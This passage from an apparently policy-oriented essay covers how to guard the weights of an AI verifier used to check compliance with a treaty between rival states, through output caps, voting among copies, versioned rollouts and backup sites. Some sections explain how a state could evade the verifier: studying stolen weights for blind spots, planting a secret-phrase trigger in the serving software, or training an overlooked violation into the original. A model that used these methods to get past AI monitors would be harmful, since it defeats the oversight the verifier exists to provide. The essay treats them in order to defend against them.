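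The bottom row shows the flow a verifier would need if it gave a million 2-bit answers a day, like those of Rowstron's auditor. No commercial chatbot could work under a cap that low, because its customers want pages of text. Thiergart and colleagues warn that caps protect weights only if the model is much larger than the output it has to send, and a verifier that answers in single words easily meets this condition. The drawback for the parties is that the reasons behind a finding would have to stay inside the site or come out rarely and under review.

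Extra copies weaken the caps unless the parties set one limit for all sites together. In the earlier example of sixty running copies, a thief with access to every site could take a different part of the file from each. One software flaw shared by all the sites could give a thief that access. If each site were allowed 50 gigabytes a year, the thief could collect the useful tenth in 12 days and the full terabyte in four months. With three sites, the useful tenth would take eight months.

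Capping how much data can leave over the cables doesn't stop someone from carrying a copy out on a disk. The custodians still need searches at the door, machines without usable ports and a second person in the room. But the cap does at least shift the danger from remote hackers to people who can physically enter the site, who are fewer and easier to watch.

### Leaks so far

Two well-known leaks of model weights resulted from developers sharing them with outsiders. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who had applied for access, and about a week later anyone could download them. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. RAND counts these as one certain and one arguable case of a leading model leaking irretrievably.

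In both the Meta and Mistral leaks, a legitimate recipient had a plain copy and one person passed it on, so nobody had to break in. A treaty body with three custodians would have far fewer recipients than Meta had, but any custodian with a plain copy could do the same. The leaks are weaker evidence of how well a guarded site would withstand a hostile state, because neither company had been guarding those copies against one.

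In April 2026 unauthorised people gained access to Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. They could use the model but did not take its weights, so Anthropic could in principle shut them out, which would be impossible if they had a copy of the weights. An intruder with the same access to a verifier would still be dangerous while it lasted, because they could learn from each query what the verifier notices and misses.

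A rival can also imitate a model without touching any copy, by training a new model on its answers, which is called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from leading American models on a large scale. The risk grows with the number of answers and hardly depends on how many copies are in storage. A verifier that gives one-word answers to a few authorised parties gives a rival much less to train on than a public chatbot does, although the inspected state learns something from each verdict.

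The short list of known weight thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. The experts also disagreed about what would stop such attacks. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

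### Whether the weights need to be secret

A theft cannot be undone, and a highly capable model would also be useful for other purposes. The harm to the treaty depends on how much worse the verifier performs against someone who has studied it in private.

Suppose B inspects A every month, and the verifier catches a violation 80 per cent of the time, or 30 per cent if A has stolen and studied the weights. Missing an inspection lowers the chance of catching a violation by 80 percentage points, while a theft lowers it by 50 points at every inspection until the parties replace the verifier. Each month of undetected theft is therefore as bad as 50/80, or 0.625, of a missed inspection. By the earlier calculation, a second copy stops being worthwhile once a theft does as much harm as 55 missed inspections, which takes 55/0.625 = 88 months, a little over seven years. For a third copy, the same calculation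 gives only nine months.

These detection rates are guesses. If the verifier still caught 80 per cent of violations after A had studied it, the parties could publish the weights. They could then stop securing particular copies, as RAND notes of any public model, and no custodian could deny anyone access to the verifier.

Some would argue that a sound verifier should keep working even after it is made public. Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A verifier that works only while it is secret fails without warning when the secret gets out. Publishing the verifier would also give all parties the same access, whereas theft gives one side an advantage without the other knowing. Guo and Tomlinson list transparency among the possible benefits of open models, since anyone can study them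 and run them locally. Outside researchers could find blind spots and report them.

Unlike a cipher, a neural network has no short key that holds the secret and that its users can change in seconds. Its blind spots come from all the weights together, and the parties can remove them only by more training, which may create others. Nobody knows how to build a model that withstands deliberate deception. Thiergart and colleagues call the reliable detection of deceptive inputs an open research problem and consider the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They are writing about data entering an AI company's systems, but the records A gives a verifier present the same difficulty.

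For now the case for secrecy is stronger, partly because the parties can publish a secret verifier later but cannot make a published one secret again. They could also test how much secrecy helps detection. Before the treaty takes effect, they could give independent experts the full weights of a trial model for six months, pay them for every violation they manage to hide, and measure how far the detection rate falls. A and B should not run this test themselves, since each would have a reason to keep quiet about the blind spots it found. If the rate fell from 80 to 78 per cent, the parties could publish the real model and stop worrying about theft. A fall to 30 per cent would show that detection depends heavily on keeping the weights secret.

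The software that computes hashes, selects records at random and checks signatures can be public, because it does not depend on secrecy the way the model's weights do. The more violations this software can catch without the model's judgement, the less a thief gains from the weights.

### Replacing a stolen verifier

Changing the locks or the encryption key does not help after a theft, because the thief already has the weights in readable form. The parties need a new model that differs enough from the old one to make the thief's practice of little use. Retraining the stolen model a little may leave many of its blind spots in place, so a successor trained separately on different data is safer.

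Training and approving a replacement for a stolen verifier could take months. Both sides have to test the new model, agree that it is good enough and record the hash of its weights. The custodians then have to deliver it to every site, and each delivery carries the usual risks of a transfer. A treaty with three sites therefore has three deliveries to protect for each replacement. To shorten the wait, the parties could train and approve a successor in advance. They would need to keep it away from the live sites, ideally encrypted, because a spare stored beside the verifier might be stolen with it.

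In the meantime, the stolen verifier still works against everyone except the thief and anyone the thief has shared the weights with. The parties may not know who has the weights, so they would do well to add human inspectors until the new model is ready. If B holds hashes of A's earlier traffic, as in Cankaya's design, and A has to keep the records, the parties can also run the new verifier on evidence from past inspections and may find violations that the thief had hidden from the old one.

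All this assumes that somebody notices the theft. RAND suggests planting a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when anyone opens it, though it says many experts think such traps don't work. A state that steals a verifier to cheat will not publish it, so nobody can rely on the file turning up online, as LLaMA did, to reveal the theft.

The parties should therefore replace the verifier on a fixed schedule, whether or not they suspect a theft. If each of two sites has a 2 per cent chance of theft a year, a new model every two years keeps the chance that a thief has the current weights below about 8 per cent, compared with 33 per cent after ten years without a replacement. But each new model must be delivered to both sites, and if each delivery carries a 0.5 per cent chance of theft, every period starts with a risk of about 1 per cent, however often the parties change the model.

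## How extra copies invite tampering and help to detect it

Each extra copy of the verifier adds a target for tampering, just as it does for theft. A thief needs only one copy, and the others do nothing to stop or reveal the theft. But extra copies can help to detect tampering, because an altered copy has to answer differently from the unaltered ones at some point for the alteration to serve any purpose. If the parties put the same question to several copies, a tamperer has to alter enough of them to control the result.

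### From one copy to five

If N holds the only copy, someone who alters the weights may also control the machine that reports their hash, and B has nothing else to check N's findings against.

With a second copy elsewhere, the parties can give both copies the same records. If one copy finds a violation by A and the other doesn't, at least one is wrong, but the parties can't tell which. B will believe the copy that found the violation, and A will believe the other.

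A referee can sometimes settle a disagreement about a model's output. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol for doing this when both parties know the model's weights and have committed to them in advance. The calculation is split into a long chain of small steps in an agreed order, and the parties trace their disagreement to one of them. They reveal only the weights and inputs for that step, so the referee can check it without running the whole model. If each question halves the range of steps in dispute, a chain of a billion steps takes about 30 questions. The paper proves that the protocol always settles on the correct answer if at least one party is honest. However, an honest machine's arithmetic has to match the referee's exactly, which can be difficult to arrange.

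With a third copy under separate control, the parties can accept any finding that at least two of the three copies produce. The table assumes that each copy has a 2 per cent chance of having been altered, independently of the others, and that all altered copies give the same wrong yes-or-no answer. The parties accept a finding only if more than half of the copies produce it.

| Copies | At least one altered | False finding accepted | No majority |
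|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | never |
| 2 | 3.96% | 0.04% | 3.92% |
| 3 | 5.88% | 0.12% | never |
| 4 | 7.76% | 0.003% | 0.23% |
| 5 | 9.61% | 0.008% | never |

The second column follows the same formula as the risk of theft and rises with every copy. The chance of accepting a false finding is far lower with several copies than with one. It is lower with two copies than with three, because both have to be wrong in the same way, but two copies leave the parties deadlocked almost 4 per cent of the time. If A holds one of the two copies, it could exploit this by altering its copy so that every inspection of A can end in a dispute, which may serve A as well as closing the site would.

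Requiring a majority also reduces availability somewhat. If each of three sites is unusable 10 per cent of the time, the verifier is unavailable 2.8 per cent of the time when two sites must agree, compared with 0.1 per cent when any one site is enough and 27 per cent when all three must agree.

The assumption of independence is weakest when the custodians are also the rivals. A has a reason to make its copy clear A, and B has a reason to make its copy accuse A. If both do so, their votes cancel out and N's copy decides every case. The parties then get the same findings as from a single copy at N, but with the theft risk of three sites. If A also wins over N, they can clear A of anything. With two more copies under other neutral custodians, A would have to win over two of the three neutrals.

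### The general rule and its assumptions

The parties need 2f + 1 copies to outvote f bad ones, since f + 1 sound copies then remain. That means three copies to outvote one bad copy, five to outvote two, and seven to outvote three. If each site has a 2 per cent chance of theft per year, going from three copies to seven raises the yearly chance of at least one theft from 5.9 to 13.2 per cent.

*Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) gives a general rule for how many machines a computer system needs to tolerate f faulty ones. The system needs 2f + 1 machines if a faulty machine can do anything, including coordinate with other faulty machines. If a faulty machine always stops in a way that others can detect, f + 1 are enough, because any answer that arrives is correct. A verifier therefore needs two copies to tolerate one outage and three to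 tolerate one false answer.

Schneider's rule requires each failure to affect only one machine. Sound machines must also start in the same state, process the same requests in the same order, and produce outputs that depend on nothing else. Any of these conditions could fail under a treaty. If half of the 2 per cent risk of alteration comes from a flaw that exposes every site, the chance of a false finding from three copies rises from 0.12 per cent to about 1 per cent. A could also give different records to different sites, so that sound copies reach different findings. The parties can prevent this by checking that every site received records with the same hash before any copy examines them.

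Some systems need 3f + 1 servers to tolerate f dishonest ones. Course notes from the University of Washington give the example of a client that accepts out-of-date information because one server missed an update and another is dishonest. Having 3f + 1 servers and waiting for 2f + 1 matching replies prevents this, because any two sets of replies then share at least one honest server. With f = 1, this means four copies and three matching replies. A verifier can probably manage with three copies if the parties can wait for every site to answer. If they have to decide while an honest site is offline, a false answer from one remaining site would tie with the correct answer from the other.

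### How libraries check their copies

Libraries have compared copies in this way for more than two decades. As academic journals moved to the web in the late 1990s, libraries that had owned printed copies were renting access to the publishers' files. LOCKSS, short for "Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", lets each library keep its own copy and check it against other libraries' copies. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) reported that about 50 libraries had been testing the system since 1999, and proposed a more secure way for libraries to vote on whether their copies match.

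In their design, a library's computer regularly invites a random sample of other computers, its peers, to vote on a journal. Each peer hashes its own copy together with a fresh challenge and returns the result, so it cannot reuse an old answer. If the votes overwhelmingly match the library's copy, the library does nothing until the next poll. If they overwhelmingly disagree, it fetches a replacement from one of the dissenting peers and counts the votes again. Any other result sets off an alarm that calls in people. *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System*, a later paper on the system, gives three months as the typical interval between polls and disagreement with 80 per cent of the votes as an example of overwhelming disagreement.

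An attacker who wants to change a journal unnoticed has to win a poll by a wide margin, because a narrow win raises an alarm. If a poll takes ten votes and the attacker needs eight, an attacker who controls a third of all peers would win about one random sample in 300. In the design by Maniatis and colleagues, the attacker can't speed this up with more computing power, because each library decides for itself when to hold a poll and its copy can change only then. With one poll every three months, the attacker would wait more than 70 years on average to win one at a given library.

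Real attackers can improve these odds by behaving well for years and recommending one another for future polls. Maniatis and colleagues simulated attackers who did this over decades with unlimited computing effort. Even when a software flaw gave the attacker a third of the peers at once, the attack raised the chance that a reader would see a damaged copy by at most a further 3.5 per cent. The system was also very likely to raise an alarm before the damage became permanent, and random faults caused few false alarms. The simulations assumed that libraries ran several independent versions of the software, so one flaw could not expose them all. LOCKSS has since rebuilt its software but kept the protocol for auditing and repair.

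A treaty body could not copy the whole scheme, because the theft risk rules out dozens of copies and random sampling is of little use with only three. It also shouldn't let one site repair itself automatically from another. The second site would have to send out all its weights, which the limits on outgoing data are meant to prevent, and a corrupted majority could overwrite the last sound copy. But the treaty body could adopt the scheme's slow pace and its alarm. With three copies, people should investigate any disagreement between files, and nobody should be able to replace the weights at every site in a single day.

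### Alterations that every copy shares

Comparing copies cannot reveal an alteration made to the original before it was copied, or a bad update that every site installs. If an engineer trained the original to overlook a certain kind of violation, every copy will overlook it too. To catch such faults, the parties need an independent check, such as a second model that another team trained on different data, or people who re-examine a random sample of cases. Two different models will sometimes disagree even when neither has been tampered with, so a disagreement is a reason to investigate but not proof of tampering.

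Intact weights can also give wrong answers if the software or hardware that runs them is faulty. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies that served the same model, Kimi K2. Some reached only 61 to 72 per cent similarity to a reference version in how the model used software tools. The paper also cites a bug at Anthropic that stopped the most likely tokens (words or pieces of words) from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. In a verifier that answers only yes or no, a bug like that could reverse the finding while the hash of the weights stayed correct.

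The hash that the parties approve should therefore cover the software and settings as well as the weights. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that works roughly this way. It identifies the software by hash, fixes the driver version, uses one type of AI chip for each request and signs a receipt for each answer. Others can then dispute an answer by running the request again. The service's defences rely partly on hardware that produces signed proof of the code it runs, so rival states would again have to trust the chip maker.

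Comparing the copies' answers can expose altered software at one site, but only if the comparison includes the input that triggers the fault. A tamperer could make the software behave normally until a secret phrase appears in A's records. Test questions would probably never contain that phrase, so the copies have to examine the actual inspection records, which means running them at several sites and exposing decrypted weights at each. Stored copies can reveal a change to the file, but they can't check a finding until someone runs them.

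### Why honest machines can disagree

Even without tampering, identical weights can give different answers to the same question. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition matters. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230. Adding 4 twice therefore leaves 1,230 unchanged, but adding the two 4s together first gives 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

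An AI model does a vast number of such additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traced most of the variation to batch size, the number of requests a server handles together. A chip that repeats the same calculation in the same conditions usually gets exactly the same result. But a busy server forms larger batches than a quiet one, and the software then splits up the sums differently. A user who sends the same question twice can therefore get two different answers, depending on how many other requests the server is handling.

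*LLM-42* (2026) explains how these small differences accumulate until they change a word. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different outputs, even though the model was set to always choose the most likely token. When they compared honest machines token by token, more than 98 per cent matched. Rounding will rarely change a one-word finding in a clear case, but it might in a close one, especially if the model reasons at length first, because one changed word can change the reasoning that follows.

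In a dispute, if A's copy clears A and the other two do not, A could blame the disagreement on rounding. The parties could agree to tolerate small differences, but A could then tune its alteration to keep the differences within the limit. If they tolerated none, rounding would keep setting off alarms even with unaltered copies, and A could dismiss a real alarm as another glitch.

Karvonen and colleagues tested how much such a tolerance can hide. They measured how far honest machines differ from a reference and flagged anything outside that range. The method caught large changes, such as storing the weights with only 4 bits each. But one of the three models varied more between two types of chip, and the wider range hid a small rise in the randomness of its answers and a bug that affected 1 per cent of tokens. Either scoring the differences in another way or using the same type of chip and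 software on both sides restored much of the method's ability to detect changes. Even then, the smallest changes took a few thousand tokens to detect. A verifier that gives one-word findings would need thousands of inspections to produce that many, so the parties should run the test on long answers to practice questions. They would also have to agree beforehand which differences count as noise.

Cankaya (2026) shows how to avoid a tolerance altogether in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. Separate chips of the same model gave bit-for-bit identical results when they used the same software, number format, batch size and division of work between chips. The exceptions came from a few software routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive, which the parties could ban. Of these conditions, only the batch size changes while a model is running, and recording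 it takes one number for each pass through the model. With that record, another party can repeat the calculation exactly, so a mismatch means a fault or a false report. A verifier doesn't serve many customers at once, so the parties could instead fix its batch size at one.

This conflicts with the advice to use different equipment at each site so that no single flaw exposes them all. Libraries can run different software because they compare stored files, which should be identical. Copies of a verifier have to calculate their answers, and *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two systems can each be consistent and still disagree. Cankaya's partial solution is a program that reproduces the rounding of four Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. Cankaya checked it mostly on parts of a small model with 4 billion weights, and once on the full calculation. If it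 works for larger models, A, B and N could use different equipment and keep the program for disputes, when an exact answer matters more than a quick one.

### Replacing a version at every site

A bad update can corrupt every copy, a half-finished one makes honest copies disagree, and an old copy that nobody destroys after an update is still worth stealing. The parties can reduce all three risks by separating delivery of a new version from its use.

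They first test the candidate and sign one hash for the whole package, including the weights, software, settings and permitted chip types. Couriers then take the package to all three sites, where it stays switched off while the old version keeps handling inspections. No site switches to the new version until all three have confirmed that the package matches the signed hash.

For the next 30 days, say, one site runs the new version on past inspections and on test cases with known answers. Its findings during this trial have no legal effect. Any party can object if the new version misses something the old one caught. A malicious update might still get through, but the delay gives the parties time to find it before they use it in a real inspection. They should not be able to shorten the delay in an emergency, because someone could claim an emergency to push through a bad version.

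All sites then switch to the new version at an agreed hour. An inspection that began under the old version finishes under it. Every finding carries the hash of the version that produced it, and the parties count votes only from copies of the same version. LOCKSS can mix old and new software in one network because the auditing protocol is the same in both, but two versions of a verifier may reach different findings without any tampering. A site that misses the switch loses its vote until it installs the new version.

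The sites store the old version, switched off, for another 60 days so that any two custodians can return to it if the new one proves faulty. Without this fallback, a custodian who found a flaw would have to choose between a faulty verifier and none. During the overlap, the three sites hold six sets of weights, and the delivery drives may hold three more. A long overlap makes it easier to recover from a bad update but gives thieves more time to steal either version.

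After the 60 days, the custodians destroy the old copies with witnesses from A, B and N present. They work from a register that lists every copy since the first delivery, including drives, temporary files and spares. To check that a disk no longer holds the old weights, the witnesses can fill it with random data and then request samples from random places. If the disk returns them all correctly, it has no room left for the old weights. This check cannot detect a copy that someone took away earlier, so the register matters as much as the wiping.

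The parties may still need the old version if A later disputes one of its findings, because only the same weights can repeat the calculation exactly. They could keep one encrypted copy for as long as the agreement allows such disputes, and record its location and destruction date in the register.

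## Backups and disaster recovery

The encrypted copy for old disputes holds a retired version of the verifier, so the parties also need a way to restore the current version after a fire, a break-in or a shutdown. Governments and companies keep backups, which are spare copies for restoring a lost system. They also plan for disaster recovery, which means getting the system running again at the same site or another one. The main American guidance is NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (SP 800-34, 2010) and the recovery controls in SP 800-53, a larger NIST catalogue. FedRAMP, which vets cloud services for the US government, reproduces the current version of those controls, 49 in all, in *Contingency Planning (CP)*.

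### How much loss and delay to accept

Planners set a recovery point objective, the point in time to which they must be able to restore the data. A site that makes a backup every midnight and burns down at noon loses 12 hours of work. Planners also set a recovery time objective, the longest the system can stay down before the harm becomes unacceptable.

A verifier's weights change only when the parties adopt a new version, so a backup made on delivery day stays current until the next replacement, perhaps two years later. But the records around the verifier change daily, including the hashes of A's traffic, the findings and the register of copies. A million 32-byte hashes fill only 32 megabytes and are of little use to a thief, so A, B and N can each keep a full set.

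The parties mainly have to choose how long restoration may take. NIST starts from the maximum tolerable downtime and sets a shorter recovery time, because staff have to redo interrupted work after a restart. Suppose A needs 30 days for a banned training run. B becomes suspicious on day 5, an inspection takes five days, and B needs the finding by day 20 to have time to stop the run. The verifier can then be down for at most ten days. If staff need two days to repeat interrupted checks, they have eight days to restart it.

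NIST advises planners to weigh the cost of downtime against the cost of recovery, which rises as the permitted delay gets shorter. For a verifier, faster recovery also means more exposure to theft.

### Hot, warm and cold standby sites

A standby site is a place where a system can run if its main site fails. NIST calls it cold if it has space, power and network connections but no computers, warm if it has some of the equipment, and hot if it has all the equipment and the staff to run it. A mirrored site also copies the main site's data in real time. NIST says mirrored sites have "virtually 100 percent availability", but a mirror would immediately copy a corrupted file.

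A hot site that keeps the verifier running is another place thieves could steal it from. But a hot site can instead keep its machines on and its staff present while the weights stay encrypted on local disks, with the key held elsewhere. Staff then need only the key to start the verifier.

The table compares these arrangements using invented but plausible figures. The main site is down 10 per cent of the time. Outages last 30 days on average, though most are shorter and a few are much longer. If a standby takes R days to start, the share of outage time that passes before it starts is 1 − e^(−R/30). The standby is also unusable 10 per cent of the time. Any site with decrypted weights has a theft risk of 2 per cent a year. Thieves are just as likely to take an encrypted file, but they also get the key in only one in 20 of those thefts.

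| Standby | Time to start | Verifier unavailable | Added theft risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 10% | none |
| Cold, chips still to order | 60 days | 8.8% | 0.1 points |
| Cold, chips in a warehouse | 14 days | 4.4% | 0.2 points |
| Warm | 3 days | 1.9% | 0.3 points |
| Hot, weights encrypted | 6 hours | 1.1% | 0.3 points |
| Hot, verifier running | immediate | 1.0% | 2 points |

The hot site with encrypted weights has almost the same availability as a second live site and adds about a seventh as much theft risk. Running the verifier at both sites all the time is worthwhile, on these figures, only if unavailability is more than about 20 times as bad as theft. A backup with no chips ready for it hardly improves availability, because most outages end before it can start.

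These results depend on the key arriving when staff need it. A custodian who can withhold the key can keep the standby shut.

### The fire in Daejeon

A fire in South Korea in 2025 showed how long recovery can take even when backups exist. On 26 September, workers were replacing batteries at the Daejeon headquarters of the National Information Resources Service, which runs much of the government's computing. Sparks from a battery started a fire that took nearly 22 hours to put out, according to The Korea Times (2025). The fire halted 709 systems, including postal services and mobile identity cards. Officials had first counted 647, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*.

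The fire destroyed 96 systems. Jennings-Trace (2025), in *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*, reports that 95 of them had backups. But none of the 96 had a standby server that could take over, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). Across the whole site, only 28 of the 647 systems in the first count had standby servers, 19 had their data copied continuously, and 352 had a backup at a remote site.

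Three days after the fire, the government expected to recover the 96 destroyed systems within a month, Lee (2025) reported in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*. After 13 days, 27 per cent of the 709 halted systems were working again. Full restoration took 95 days, until 30 December, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. The agency's director said that, apart from one shared drive, only data from the day of the fire was hard to recover, The Asia Business Daily reported. Most systems came close to a recovery point of one day, but some took three months to restore.

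The exception was G-Drive, where civil servants stored their working documents. It had no outside backup, and the fire destroyed about 858 terabytes. The Asia Business Daily first put the number of civil servants affected at about 191,000, in 74 agencies. Its later article, *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*, gives 125,000 actual users. The personnel ministry lost a great deal because it had reportedly kept all its work on the drive rather than on its own PCs. The explanation at the time was that G-Drive's storage was too large and too slow for an outside backup. That reason would not apply to a verifier, since a terabyte of weights fits on one ordinary disk.

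South Korea has since sorted about 15,000 government systems into four grades, according to 한 (2026), in *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다*, for ZDNet Korea. Systems in the top grade must be running again within an hour and need a second site that performs the same functions. The time limits for the other three grades are 3 to 12 hours, one to five days, and three weeks. Backups and recovery drills are now compulsory. But a year after the fire, 20 of the police's 25 important systems still had no separate recovery system, and some were waiting for a budget, according to 김 (2026), in *[단독] '국정자원 화재 잊었나'...경찰 25개 정보시스템 중 20개 재해복구 미구축*.

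### What a restart needs besides the weights

Chips are likely to take longest to replace. NIST gives three ways to prepare: a contract with a supplier for fast delivery, a store of spare equipment, or an arrangement to use someone else's compatible machines. Suppliers may have many customers to help after a large disaster, and NIST notes that they often put health and safety services first. Stored equipment costs money and becomes obsolete. But a verifier may need the same type of chip to reproduce its earlier answers exactly, and manufacturers stop selling old types, so the parties should probably buy spares at the start. Unlike spare weights, spare chips contain nothing secret, so the custodians need only seal them and check them for tampering.

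The standby also needs the exact software and settings that the parties approved. Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, a weight enclave runs only tested and signed code, so staff can't write a repair and run it on the spot. If the fire also destroyed the signing key, they can't sign the repair, so the key needs its own backup.

To check that the restored verifier works, staff need the test cases that the parties use for new versions. A could use them to learn what the checks miss, so the custodians have to keep the test cases secret and store them apart from the weights.

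Trained staff are harder to keep in reserve. NIST warns that a disaster may leave a site's own staff unable to respond, and suggests training an alternate team from another area. Thiergart and colleagues require two people with the highest clearance to be in the protected area at all times. Filling two posts day and night takes about ten people working ordinary weeks. If the standby's weights stay encrypted, those ten people can't steal a usable copy by themselves, so they add less risk than the staff of a live site.

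The recovery team also needs its instructions. 김 (2026) reported in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'* that South Korea's state audit office blamed the scale of the Daejeon disaster on illegal electrical work, a poor first response and weak backup arrangements. According to the headline, the manual was on PCs. The controls FedRAMP lists require an organisation to give copies of its recovery plan to key people and to protect the plan from disclosure. Both requirements matter for a verifier because the plan describes where the spare weights are and who can release them.

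### The 3-2-1 rule, offline copies and unalterable copies

A common rule of thumb, which Jennings-Trace repeats, is to keep three copies of any data on two kinds of storage, with one copy at another site. The working copy counts as one of the three. For a verifier, one live site, an encrypted tape in the same building and an encrypted disk in another city would meet the rule. Under the table's assumptions, two encrypted backups in storage add about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly theft risk, while two more plain copies would add nearly four points.

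The rule protects against accidental loss, but it does not limit who can read the copies or block access to them. N could follow the rule by keeping three copies that N's government could seize in one afternoon.

An offline backup has no connection to any network, so an intruder who controls the live site can't reach it without physical access. An unalterable backup sits on storage that rejects changes and deletions for a fixed period, even from administrators. Because the weights don't change between versions, the custodians can write them once and lock them. This protects the backup against sabotage and false updates, but an unalterable file is as easy to read or copy as any other. None of the 49 controls on FedRAMP's list specifically requires an offline backup, but the list does include encrypting backups and having two people approve any deletion. For a verifier, those two people should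 come from rival parties.

Unalterable storage conflicts with the duty to destroy old versions on schedule. The custodians can set the storage lock to expire on the agreed destruction date. If they need to retire a version sooner, they can destroy every copy of its decryption key, which makes the file unreadable.

### The LastPass breach

LastPass stores its customers' passwords in encrypted files called vaults. In August 2022 an intruder got into a developer's computer and took source code and technical documents. According to LastPass, the intruder then targeted one of the four engineers with access to the keys to its cloud backups. A flaw in media software on the engineer's home computer let the intruder record the engineer's master password. The intruder used it to open the company's internal vault, then took the keys and copied backups of customers' vaults from cloud storage. Because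 the intruder used valid credentials, LastPass had trouble telling the copying from legitimate work.

LastPass did not hold its customers' master passwords, so the passwords inside the stolen vaults were still encrypted. But website addresses were not encrypted, so the thieves could see which vaults were worth attacking. They could also guess master passwords on their own machines, with no lockout after failed attempts. Changing the master password afterwards did not protect the stolen copy, which still opened with the old one.

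Custodians can avoid part of this attack by encrypting the weights with a random 256-bit key, which no thief could guess. They would still be vulnerable to the rest of it. The company had separated its backups from the live service, but the keys to them could be reached from one person's computer. A thief with a stolen backup of a verifier could also decrypt it if its key leaked later, even if the custodians had since changed the key on their own copies.

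### Restoring under a limit on outgoing data

Limits on outgoing data slow recovery as well as theft. At 50 gigabytes a month, sending a terabyte of weights from a surviving site to a new one would take 20 months. Staff could carry an encrypted disk instead, but only if the surviving site's custodian cooperates, the roads are open and someone can prepare the disk safely during an emergency.

Placing encrypted copies at the standby sites in advance removes most of this delay. After a disaster, the custodians only have to send the key. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so it would get through in less than a second even under a cap of 400 kilobytes an hour. A cap that protects the weights therefore does nothing to protect the key, and the custodians have to guard it in other ways, for example by dividing it.

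The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues has no backup rules of its own. Availability is one of its stated goals, but contingency planning is not among its ten families of controls. It adds requirements to SP 800-53 only where organisations have to start work years ahead, and leaves most other controls to existing standards for high-security systems. A later version is to build on those standards, including FedRAMP's.

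Backups could be expensive because the controls on FedRAMP's list require a backup storage site to have protection equivalent to the main site's, with no exception for encrypted files whose key is elsewhere. If this rule were applied literally, each vault holding an encrypted disk would need the guards, shielding and double doors of a live site. A treaty body could reasonably accept less protection for a disk that nobody can read, if it is sure the key never enters the building. But an ordinary warehouse would not be enough, because a thief who takes the disk can wait for the key to leak.

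### Restoration tests

An untested backup may be damaged, or its key may be wrong. The custodians can check for damage without exposing the weights by comparing the encrypted file's hash with the one in the register. If they encrypt the file in blocks, they can later check the key by decrypting one block inside a sealed machine and comparing the block's hash with the approved one.

Neither check shows that people can restart the verifier in time. The parties can practise this as often as they like with a harmless dummy model of the same size. They can also run a full test with the real weights, which adds little theft risk. If running the standby carries a theft risk of 2 per cent per year, running it for two days a year adds about 0.01 percentage points, plus any risk from moving the key. The SP 800-53 catalogue includes full recovery tests, but FedRAMP leaves them out of all three of its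 security classes. The most demanding class requires only a test that restores selected functions from a sample of the backups.

FedRAMP also leaves optional a control that involves disrupting a system on purpose to see whether the organisation copes. A treaty body could switch off the main site on a random day and time how long the standby takes to start. The test would reveal missing parts and slow procedures. It would reveal less about the risk of denial, since A could cooperate in every drill and still obstruct a restart when one is really needed.

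### When a co-owner wants the outage

Recovery practice mostly assumes a single owner who wants the system back. NIST's guide, written for American agencies, gives one senior official final authority to activate the recovery plan. A shared verifier has no such official. If A has closed the live site, A can insist that the fault is minor and the standby isn't needed. The parties can make such disputes less likely by agreeing on a measurable trigger, such as the site's failure to answer test questions for 24 hours, after which B or N can start the standby without A's consent.

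NIST advises organisations that act as each other's standby to test whether their systems are compatible and to consider what the partner's staff could see. If A and B made such an arrangement, each would depend on the other's help when the other had most reason to refuse it.

A can also exploit the time the standby takes to start. If that is three days, A can close its site for two days every week and keep the verifier down 29 per cent of the time without the standby ever taking over. The agreement should therefore require the standby to start based on total downtime in a month, and to keep running for a fixed period once it has started. A 90-day period adds about half a percentage point of theft risk each time the standby starts.

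A thief might cause an outage so that the weights are decrypted at a site with hurried, less experienced staff. The controls FedRAMP lists call for recovery plans that restore a system without weakening its original protection. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls* adds that organisations should consider whether keeping a system running conflicts with shutting it down automatically. If the main site shuts down after detecting an intruder, immediately starting a standby with the same software may give the intruder another chance. But if the parties insist on investigating first, A can fake an intrusion to gain time. Human inspectors could cover a gap of a few days, in line with NIST's advice to use manual methods for short disruptions. For longer gaps, B needs a standby that A can't prevent from starting. Whether A can prevent it depends on which country the standby is in and who holds its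 key.

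## Placing copies in different countries and under different parties

To stop A from keeping the standby shut, the parties have to put it where A's government can't control it, and physical distance alone doesn't ensure that. Physical distance stops a fire, flood or attack at one site from reaching the other. Technical distance means the sites share no power grid, network or supplier whose failure would stop both. Political distance means no single government or owner can order both to shut.

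Suppose N keeps two live sites 800 kilometres apart in its own country. They draw power from separate grids and use equipment from different firms, so a flood or a faulty part at one leaves the other running. But if N's cabinet gives in to pressure from A and refuses an inspection, officials can easily block it at both sites. If N's government would refuse one inspection in twenty, B loses one in twenty whether N has one site or two, and the second site gives thieves another target.

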